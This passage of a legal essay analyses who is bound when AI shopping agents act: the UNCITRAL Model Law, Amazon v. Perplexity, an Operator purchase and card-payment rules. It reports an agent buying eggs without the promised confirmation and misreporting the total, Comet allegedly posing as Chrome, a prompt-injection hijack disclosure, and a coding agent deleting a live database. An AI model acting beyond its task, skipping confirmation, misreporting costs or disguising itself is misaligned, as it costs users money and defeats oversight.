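A newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, deals directly with unpredictable software. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 1, an automated system may be deterministic or not, and the guide confirms that the law covers AI.

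Article 7 attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties to the contract have agreed on. Without one, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

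These factors matter because the drafters assumed that a third party might run the system, as providers of AI agents do. The woman deployed the AI agent for this purchase and received the tablets, so the order is very probably hers, even if the provider controlled most of the settings. The Model Law leaves any claim she has against the provider to other law.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, provides a defence that the Uniform Act lacks. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the person it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't. Unlike the American right to undo errors, this defence covers a mistake by the user's own software. It would probably release her from an order for 100 boxes if the shop should have noticed the mistake, but it probably wouldn't release the man with the $900 bicycle,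 because the shop had no reason to suspect a $400 limit.

The defence has two weaknesses for consumers. As people learn that AI agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, and as providers warn them about it, a shop can more easily argue that the user should have expected the mistake. Article 8 also applies only "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", so a shop could exclude it in its terms, and the user's AI agent could accept those terms just before making the mistake.

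### The European view

In Europe, *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes the AI agent as a technical means of expressing a person's will. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2012, in a case about a customer who typed "not yet known" as a passenger's name on a flight-booking site. It held that the person who uses a computer system makes the statements sent through it, and that their meaning depends on how a human recipient would understand them, not on how the computer would process them.

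This sounds like the American tool view, but Rida reaches a different result when the software exceeds a limit set by its user. She combines this view with the civil-law rules on mandates, under which a representative can bind someone only within the powers given. If an AI agent exceeds clear instructions, its act generally does not bind the user unless apparent authority applies, and she directs further claims against the company that supplied the tool. The man who set a $400 limit would then have a good defence against the shop that wants $900, whereas an American court would probably make him pay.

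Rida's account doesn't explain how software that is only a means of expression, like a pen, could exceed its powers. A court could instead treat the $900 order as the man's own statement, sent by mistake, and apply its national rules on error. Those rules vary, and some make the mistaken party compensate the other side for relying on the statement.

Many European consumers can avoid the argument because EU law lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The woman could send back 99 unopened boxes of tablets however the order came about, though she might have to pay the postage. The right does not cover goods made to the customer's specifications, so if the shop built the $900 bicycle to measurements in the order, the man would have to rely on his $400 limit.

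## When the user permits and the website forbids: Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent that ticks "I agree" at a new shop may be accepting terms that ban AI agents, even though its user has given it permission to shop there. The Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to deal with such a conflict in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's AI agent out of its customers' accounts, although the customers had given it access.

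### The dispute

Perplexity, an AI company, launched a web browser called Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only for subscribers who paid $200 a month. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can look for goods on a website and buy them. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive in September, but on 2 October Perplexity made Comet free to everyone. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued on 4 November, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026).

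Amazon objected partly because, in its view, Comet disguised the Assistant. A browser identifies itself to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, which made the Assistant look like a human shopper and made it harder to block. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have identified the Assistant, and it called Amazon's action bullying.

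On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of the site and required it to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. Perplexity had asked for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the order proved wrong, but Chesney did not order one.

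The injunction never took effect. Chesney had suspended it for a week, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

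Amazon has since filed an amended complaint in the trial court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that data from its own servers contradicted. If the allegation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on that. Constantin also reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

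### Which computer contacted Amazon

The panel took much of its technical understanding from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by a digital-rights group in support of Perplexity. Comet looks like one AI agent but has three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI systems that work out what to do run on Perplexity's servers. Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to reorder detergent from Amazon:

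1. The browser on her laptop requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
3. The servers choose the next step, such as pressing "Add to basket", and send an instruction back to the laptop.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the result to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the order is placed. Her password stays on the laptop, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. But Perplexity's servers may receive any private information shown on the screen, and they determine which button to click.

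Each side stressed a different part of this process. According to the legal podcast Law, disrupted, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari, which helps people reach websites without Apple visiting them. Amazon replied that servers that direct each step inside a customer's account are not passive. The Safari comparison fits the first and last steps, when the browser exchanges data with Amazon, but not the middle of the process, because Safari doesn't choose products for its users.

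### "Whoever" and "access"

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer on the internet, and that it did so without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel's analysis did not go past the access requirement, which rests on the word "accesses" in the statute.

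The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". But the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, so Perplexity could still be liable if the Assistant was Perplexity's tool.

The panel therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's system. It applied the definition of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court said the word meant entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Only the user's browser had entered Amazon's system, so the panel concluded that the user had accessed it, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

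This is a sensible reading of a statute about breaking into computers. It does little to settle who made the decisions after the computer was accessed. Perplexity's servers may have picked one detergent over another, but the court did not have to attribute that choice to anyone.

Amazon's second claim was under California's computer-access law, which also covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed. The panel held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because the California law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that person was the user. Going by the account in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this is the least convincing part of the ruling. More than one person can cause the same access, and a company whose servers send the command for each click is an obvious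 candidate.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social-network accounts in one place. Facebook users let it into their accounts, and it used that access to collect their information and to promote itself through messages to their friends. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough to authorize access once Facebook had expressly revoked permission.

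The court gave the example of a man who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box and her permission to borrow the jewellery inside. He brings a shotgun to the bank, which throws him out and bans him. He can't go back just because he has the key, since he needs both the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building. On that reasoning, Amazon had a strong case because it had told Perplexity to stay off its site and Perplexity had continued to access it.

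The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* on the question of access and did not question the rule about consent. Most of the analysis in *Power Ventures* concerned authorisation, and the court had assumed, without much discussion, that the company accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures' own systems also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant did more than that extension, but both worked through the user's browser.

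| Product | What contacted the website | What it did there | Did the company "access" the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's own systems | Collected data and caused messages to go out | Yes (the court assumed it) |
| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser | Collected data already sent to the user | No |
| Comet | The user's browser | Navigated and bought goods on Perplexity's instructions | Probably not |
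| A dot on OpenAI's cloud computer | The provider's computer | Could sign in and shop | Undecided |

In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about data access, had attacked the March order for ignoring what was new about the case. He complained that Chesney never asked whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with borrowed login details, or whether agency law matters. The complaint is fair, but a fuller analysis might not have changed her conclusion. Under *Power Ventures*, a human assistant would need the website's permission too, so only the comparison with a browser was likely to help Perplexity.

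The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The rule applied even though Amazon was suing for a civil remedy, because the same words define the crime. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity were the intruder, its users might be criminals too, for helping it access Amazon's servers. They doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

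The ruling doesn't entirely remove that concern. The panel held that the user accesses Amazon, which makes her the "whoever" in the statute, so a prosecutor or Amazon could ask whether *her* access was authorised. She has a good defence under existing law, at least for an ordinary breach of Amazon's terms, because the court in *Power Ventures* held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough on its own for liability under the Act. Her defence would be much weaker if Amazon closed her account and she opened another to let the Assistant back in.

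### What the ruling leaves open

The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, because a company that never accessed Amazon didn't need any. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel also left undecided whether Amazon had proved the required $5,000 loss. Chesney had found that Amazon had, based on the hours its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Because this was an appeal of a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

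Amazon could still sue Perplexity for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here Amazon's servers) or for inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon. The trespass claim would be hard to prove if Comet sends no more traffic than a human shopper. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected such a claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers.

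A different design could also change the result. The panel left open whether a company would itself be accessing a website if it controlled its AI agent more closely, or if its servers contacted the site directly. That question is pressing for OpenAI's dots. If a user tells a dot to buy detergent from Amazon and it signs in from its cloud computer, the request reaches Amazon from a machine that OpenAI runs. If the same dot does the job on her laptop, the case looks much more like Comet. OpenAI's legal exposure may be quite different in the two cases, even though the user has given the same permission.

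Eric Goldman, a law professor, calls the point at which a provider becomes responsible "undefined and currently invisible". In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software and RMG kept helping, for example by relaying purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He expects courts to examine closely what providers do for their users.

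### The footnote about Amazon's terms

In a footnote, the panel added that its decision does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Amazon can therefore still forbid its customers to shop through an AI agent. The ruling also makes such a ban easier to enforce in one respect, because a customer accused of breaking it would struggle to argue that Perplexity was the one using the site.

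The ban binds her only if she validly agreed to it, so the tests from *Berman* and *Chabolla* apply to Amazon's screens as well as to a provider's. If she did agree, using Comet breaches the contract even if she has forgotten the clause. Amazon would struggle to prove much loss from one order of detergent, since it made the sale. It could argue that she skipped the advertisements, but it would have to show how much money it lost as a result. Amazon is much more likely to cancel the order or close her account than to sue her.

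That can be a serious penalty for someone who depends on the account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's head of product threatened to ban any user who experimented with one kind of automated access. A company that breaks a site's terms on a large scale risks more. The data firm hiQ won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the federal anti-hacking law but later lost on the contract claim, because it had collected data and used fake profiles in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

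The user's agreement with the provider is no defence against the shop. Under OpenAI's terms, she decides what authority a dot has, but OpenAI can't release her from a promise she made to Amazon. If she knew about the ban, she chose to break it. If she didn't, she could reasonably complain that the provider should have warned her, since a provider that sells a shopping agent is much better placed to know which large shops forbid it.

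The position is stranger when the AI agent opens the account itself. Suppose it finds a new shop for dishwasher tablets and, to place an order, ticks a box accepting terms that ban automated purchasing. The order breaches the very terms the agent accepted to place it. The shop could try to cancel, but a user who wants the tablets could argue that the shop waived the ban because its software accepted an order it might have blocked. That argument is much weaker if the agent disguised itself as Chrome.

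Disguising an AI agent can also hurt the user if the agent buys the wrong thing, because the disguise strengthens the shop's case for estoppel. If the agent identifies itself, the shop can refuse it or ask for confirmation of an odd order. Identifying the agent might therefore have protected the user from a bad purchase, but it would also have made it easier for Amazon to block the software she chose.

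### Whose permission is it?

Pattison et al. published the best case for the user a few weeks before the appeal ruling. They argue that someone who acts through a delegate is exercising a right she already has, and that the delegate claims no right of its own.

Pattison and colleagues compare this to a relative who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient, where a hospital that shuts out the relative shuts out the patient's own authority. They also compare an AI agent to a browser, which websites generally let people choose. McCarthy likewise asks why someone who may log in and buy a toaster can't have software do it for her.

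The argument depends on what the user is entitled to. If Amazon's terms give her an account that she may use only in person, she has no right to send a delegate, just as the holder of a non-transferable season ticket can't send a friend to the match. Pattison and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that websites may have reason to exclude human delegates, because a friend who borrows an account gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself. That is true of the software, but the company behind it does gain. Perplexity gets a more attractive product and can see what its users buy, and Meta would get its cut of what Muse buys.

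Amazon's argument starts from the bank analogy in *Power Ventures*. On this view, a user can give an agent access to her login, money and order history, but she can't consent on Amazon's behalf to having someone else's software in its store. Amazon also has good reasons to care what enters its customers' accounts. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, disclosed in October 2025 that planted instructions could hijack Comet, and a hijacked AI agent inside an account with a stored card is a problem for Amazon as well as the customer. The panel thought Amazon's evidence of such risks was limited, but its finding concerned only the evidence in this case.

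Amazon also has commercial reasons for the lawsuit. Its advertising business took in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and an AI agent doesn't look at advertisements. Perplexity presents this as the real motive. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. A website that depends on advertising understandably wants human visitors, but it is harder to see why an anti-hacking law should protect that interest.

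Pattison and colleagues would let websites restrict users' AI agents only to prevent concrete harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and only by the least restrictive means. They would also require AI agents to identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them. Both companies fall short of that standard, Amazon because of its blanket refusal and Perplexity because it declined to identify the Assistant. The proposal seems a better basis for a rule than either side's position in court. It isn't current American law, though, and users have no general right to make a shop accept their AI agents.

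The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had supported Perplexity's reading of the law, called the ruling "a win for user control". That is true as far as the claim that Perplexity broke into Amazon is concerned. The panel held that the user was the visitor, so Perplexity needed no authorisation of its own. It did not hold that users can authorise an AI agent to enter a website whose owner objects. Its reasoning depended on the task the user gave and the computer that carried it out, not on her click to sign up with Perplexity.

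Treating the AI agent as a tool worked against the man with the $900 bicycle, but here it gives the user more freedom than she would have with a human helper. She can probably have software on her own laptop order detergent from Amazon without anyone breaking federal law, even if Amazon has told the software's maker to stay out. If she instead gave her password to a friend, and he logged in from his own laptop after Amazon had told him to stay out, he would be the one accessing Amazon, and under *Power Ventures* her permission would not protect him.

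## When an AI agent buys what the user did not ask for: the Operator egg purchase

The customers in Amazon's case wanted Comet to shop for them. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, only asked OpenAI's Operator to look for eggs, but it bought him a dozen for $31.43. Operator was an early AI agent that used its own web browser, and OpenAI offered it as a preview to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Fowler described the purchase in his Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

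### What Operator did

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ...". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card's app alerted him to a purchase.

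The eggs cost $13.19, plus $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, $3 for priority handling and 25 cents for a bag. Operator declined an Instacart membership. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI had said that Operator would ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it bought the eggs without asking Fowler. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his was not the only case. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements, but Fowler doesn't mention a refund.

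OpenAI retired Operator later in 2025 and moved its abilities into ChatGPT. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before it makes a purchase and refuses risky tasks such as bank transfers. The permission step still relies on the model to ask, as Operator should have done before buying the eggs.

ChatGPT Wallet makes the approval harder to skip. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the card network issues a substitute card number, called a token, only after the user has approved the purchase. An AI agent that doesn't get approval therefore has no number to enter at checkout. But this safeguard doesn't help when the shop already has the user's card on file, as Instacart did.

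### Did Fowler authorise the purchase?

Fowler almost certainly did not give Operator actual authority to buy eggs, because "find" does not normally mean "buy". A human assistant with the same instruction would have reported a price. The remark about Mercato supports this reading, since Fowler let Operator fill a basket to see the total.

Instacart's best argument would be that nobody hands over an address and a login just to compare prices. But delivery fees depend on the address, and Fowler says Operator needed the logins to search. He also had reason to think Operator would ask before buying anything, because OpenAI had said it would.

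Even if "find" had meant "get", the whole $31.43 would have been hard to justify, because someone told to find the cheapest eggs has no reason to pay $3 for priority handling. A tip is customary, and the $5.99 price is not a fair comparison because Fowler would have needed four cartons, costing $23.96 before fees, to reach Mercato's minimum.

Fowler has a weaker case under the tool view, which makes the order his own whatever he told the software. His case is still better than that of the man with the $900 bicycle, who wanted a bicycle and disputed only the price. In the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's example, the computer that binds its owner is programmed to reorder goods within set parameters. Fowler had set no parameters for buying, because he had not asked Operator to buy anything.

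### What Instacart could see

Instacart received an order from Fowler's account, with his card and his address. If it thought Fowler was placing the order himself, apparent authority is hard to apply, as it was in the detergent example. OpenAI had named Instacart as one of the companies it was working with on Operator, so Instacart may have been able to recognise the software. That would not have helped Fowler much, because a shop that knew Operator was supposed to ask before buying would have had more reason to think he had approved the order.

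Estoppel depends partly on whether Fowler was careless, and a court could decide that either way. He gave new software access to accounts with saved cards and then left the room, but the maker had already told users that the software would not buy without asking.

The alert on his phone matters more. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person can also be liable if he knows someone mistakenly believes a transaction is on his account and does not take reasonable steps to correct the mistake. Once Fowler saw the alert, he knew Instacart was about to send a shopper for eggs he had not ordered. If he had time to cancel and did nothing, Instacart could probably hold him to the order from that point. If he tried to cancel and Instacart refused, its case would be much weaker.

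### Whether keeping the eggs ratifies the order

The eggs arrived at Fowler's door. He does not say what he did with them, but if he cooked them knowing how Operator had bought them, he very probably ratified the purchase. He would then owe the full $31.43, because he could not ratify the purchase of the eggs but reject the priority fee.

Operator's false total complicates this, because a person who eats the eggs believing they cost $19.68 does not know all the material facts. But Fowler had the alert from his card's app and worked out the fees himself. A user without such an alert would have a better argument that she did not know the facts, at least until her card statement arrived.

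The user does not ratify the purchase by leaving the carton on his doorstep if he promptly tells Instacart that he never ordered it and offers to give it back. The shop probably won't want the eggs, since it can hardly resell them after they have been left outside. If it tells him to keep them, he can eat them without ratifying the purchase.

Ratification could also affect a claim against OpenAI. A principal who ratifies usually gives up his claim against the agent for exceeding authority, unless he ratified only to limit his losses. Even if OpenAI was not Fowler's legal agent, it could cite the omelette as evidence that he lost less than $31.43.

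### Debit cards and Regulation E

Fowler might owe Instacart for the eggs and still get his money back from his bank, or the reverse, because payment law has its own definitions of an unauthorised payment. In the United States, the definition depends on the type of card.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover debit cards. Under them, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. Fowler paid by credit card, but if Instacart had charged his debit card and he had refused the eggs, the transfer would appear to meet this definition, because he gave no actual authority and would have received no benefit.

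The word "person" would be a problem for Fowler, because the regulation defines it to cover people and organisations but not software. If Operator was his tool, he initiated the transfer himself and has no claim. He would have to argue that OpenAI initiated it, which is at least plausible, since Operator ran on OpenAI's computers and bought something he had not requested.

A bigger obstacle is that the definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. This exclusion applies until the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. In the official commentary's example, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is fully liable for what that person spends, even if the person exceeds the authority given.

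Fowler could reply that he handed over a grocery login, not a debit card, and the two do differ. But he would probably lose, because a login that lets its holder spend from a bank account by pressing a button looks very much like a means of access. This rule is much harsher on the user of an AI agent than agency law is, because once she has given the agent access, her instructions hardly matter.

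The commentary does protect a consumer when someone obtains her access device by fraud or robbery. A user might rely on this if a criminal planted an instruction in a web page that led the AI agent to send him money from her account, since she never furnished him with anything. Her bank could answer that she furnished the access device to the AI agent, which made the payment.

If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's liability depends on how soon she reports the problem.

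| When the consumer reports | Most she can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | Also the full amount of any later transfers that a report within the 60 days would have prevented |

The limits in the first two rows apply to lost or stolen access devices. Under the commentary, a bank cannot use a consumer's carelessness to raise any of the limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. So she may owe $50 if she loses that card, but she may owe everything her AI agent spent even if she gave it careful instructions.

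### Credit cards and apparent authority

The Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorised use as use by someone other than the cardholder, when that person lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit from the use. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of such use, and owes nothing for use after she notifies the card issuer. If the issuer sues, it must prove that the use was authorised or that the conditions for charging her the $50 were met.

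The reference to apparent authority makes the shop's reasonable beliefs relevant. Courts have mostly ruled against people who lend their cards. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man gave his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the man had to pay because he had voluntarily given his associate the card. A user who types a spending limit into an AI agent and connects her card is in much the same position.

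Fowler has a technical argument that Martin lacked. The statute lists three kinds of authority and leaves out estoppel. If Instacart believed that Fowler himself was ordering, it had no belief about an agent's authority, so the use might be unauthorised even though Instacart could have held him to the order by estoppel. But courts have not separated apparent authority from estoppel so strictly. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the Second Circuit held that an employer who failed to examine his card statements had given a dishonest employee apparent authority for later charges. By similar reasoning, a court could probably find apparent authority in a saved card and a shared login.

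If Fowler won, the $50 limit alone would not help him, because the eggs cost less than $50. But he would probably pay nothing. The large card networks promise cardholders zero liability for most unauthorised charges, and the official commentary on Regulation Z, the Act's implementing rule, bars even the $50 charge when someone orders online using only a card number.

### A $900 camera after the user revoked access

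Suppose a woman opens her provider's app on Monday and removes her AI agent's access to an electronics shop that has her card details saved, but a fault keeps the login active. On Wednesday the AI agent orders a $900 camera and has it sent to her old flat, where it disappears.

She has a much better case than Fowler on actual authority because she expressly withdrew it. She also received no benefit, and it is hard to call the software her tool after she switched it off. If anyone other than her initiated the payment, it was the provider, a company that kept running the software after she told it to stop.

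If the charge was on a debit card, she may still owe the whole $900. She furnished the means of access, and Regulation E requires her to notify the bank that the permission has ended, which pressing a button in the provider's app does not do. If she had also told her bank on Monday, the transfer would have been unauthorised and she would owe nothing for it.

The credit card rule leaves more room for argument. The shop did not know about the revocation, so if it had dealt with her AI agent before, apparent authority may have continued until Wednesday. Utah's highest court applied apparent authority broadly in *Walker Bank v. Jones* (1983). Two women had asked their banks for cards in their husbands' names, then told the banks that they would no longer pay for the husbands' purchases. The court held the women liable anyway, because the cards still gave shops reason to think the husbands were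 authorised.

Later commentary on Regulation Z is more favourable to cardholders. It makes a cardholder liable for charges by someone who exceeds the authority she gave, but only until she notifies the issuer that this person may no longer use the card. If the woman told her issuer on Monday, she should owe nothing. If she told only the provider, she could owe anything from nothing to $900, depending on what the shop had reason to believe.

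When an AI agent uses a card saved at a shop, the payment looks the same as one the woman makes herself. Even if she tells the bank, it may be able to stop the agent's payments only by cancelling her card. A separate token for each AI agent would let the bank block that agent's payments and leave her card working.

### Consent in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. Otherwise, the bank must generally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank's record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent.

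If Fowler were in Europe, he would say that he consented to a search but not to a payment. His bank might reply that he consented by giving Operator a way to pay, but the European rules have no equivalent of Regulation E's exclusion for furnished access. The bank could instead accuse him of gross negligence, which can make a payer liable for the full loss. That argument is weak here because the payer's duty is to protect the card and security details that the bank issued, and Fowler shared the login to a grocery site.

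He might also have received a warning, because banks in the EU and the UK must normally check an online payer's identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The check must be tied to a particular amount and payee, much like Wallet's approval screen. Banks can skip it for some payments, including many online payments of up to €30, about what the eggs cost. Under the EU directive, a payer whose bank did not require the check bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently.

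The $900 camera would almost certainly trigger the check unless the bank relied on another exemption. If the AI agent passed the check, the woman could argue that she had withdrawn her consent on Monday. Both laws let a payer withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment is unauthorised. But the bank and the payer agree on how she gives consent, so the bank may insist that she should have told it rather than the provider. The bank would still have to explain why a payment she never approved counts as authorised.

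Agency law becomes partly relevant again with UK credit cards. Under section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a cardholder is not liable for use by another person who is neither acting as her agent nor to be treated as her agent. A British bank seeking the $900 from her would therefore need an argument about authority similar to an American bank's.

A European user who approves a €140 payment for detergent has authorised it, even if she wanted only one bottle. If she consented in advance without fixing an amount, and a payment made through the shop was higher than she could reasonably have expected, she may be able to claim a refund within eight weeks of the payment. That right was designed for charges such as hotel and car-hire bills, but it also suits purchases by an AI agent that reorders household goods.

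### Card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

Card networks have their own dispute system, in which the customer's bank can take a payment back from the merchant's bank. In mid-2026, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, said that Visa would apply essentially its usual rules to purchases by AI agents. American Bazaar reports that he thinks what matters is whether the consumer really intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He added that this might change where the consumer and merchant both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems.

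Taken literally, Forestell's first question favours Fowler, because he never intended to buy eggs. But if his bank took the $31.43 back, Instacart would lose the money even though it delivered what the order specified. OpenAI, whose safeguard failed, would lose nothing, because this kind of dispute moves money between the customer's bank and the shop's and does not involve the AI agent's provider.

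ChatGPT Wallet gives each side better evidence of what the user approved. Park's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean account of the launch, summarises its terms. The user's approval covers only the shop, items, amount, card and delivery details on the approval screen, and a material change before payment requires a new approval. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for a gift costing around $100 and approves a set of herbs for $66.30 including tax. If the agent bought a $96 set instead, the approval record would help the user prove that she had not authorised it.

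The same record works against her if she approves the wrong thing. The terms leave refunds and cancellations to the shop and card disputes to the card's issuer. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) to preserve existing protections for "eligible disputes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example, but a working gift that nobody wanted is not defective. Section 14 of OpenAI's service terms already makes the user responsible for transactions on her behalf, so she would struggle to pass the cost to OpenAI.

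For now, Wallet accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. Park reports that it rejects debit cards, so purchases through Wallet don't fall under Regulation E or its exclusion for furnished access. That exclusion can still apply when a dot pays with a debit card saved at a shop.

The approval screen may change. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to let AI agents buy within limits on spending, categories of goods or periods of time. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes this because, she says, an AI agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. But she thinks payment systems are not ready. In her example, a user gives an AI agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday, and it books non-refundable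 flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment is within the budget, and each business delivers what the AI agent ordered.

Existing rules already point to the user as the one who bears such a loss. Wagman says that no rule today decides the question, but that is true only of rules written for AI agents. The user gave the agent access and a budget, so her bank will treat the payments as authorised, and the airline made no mistake. She has no practical claim against the company whose software chose the weekend.

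Wagman would settle the matter in advance, perhaps by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made businesses that had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Under that principle, OpenAI would pay for the eggs, since it could have prevented the purchase by making Operator ask first. The holiday case is harder because the provider could have checked the dates with the user, but she could also have typed them in herself with almost no effort.

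## When an AI agent causes damage beyond its task: the PocketOS deletion

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can cause a loss that, unlike the family's wrong flights, involves no seller to complain to and no card payment to reverse. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose product car rental businesses use to manage their reservations, payments and vehicles.

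### The deletion and the recovery

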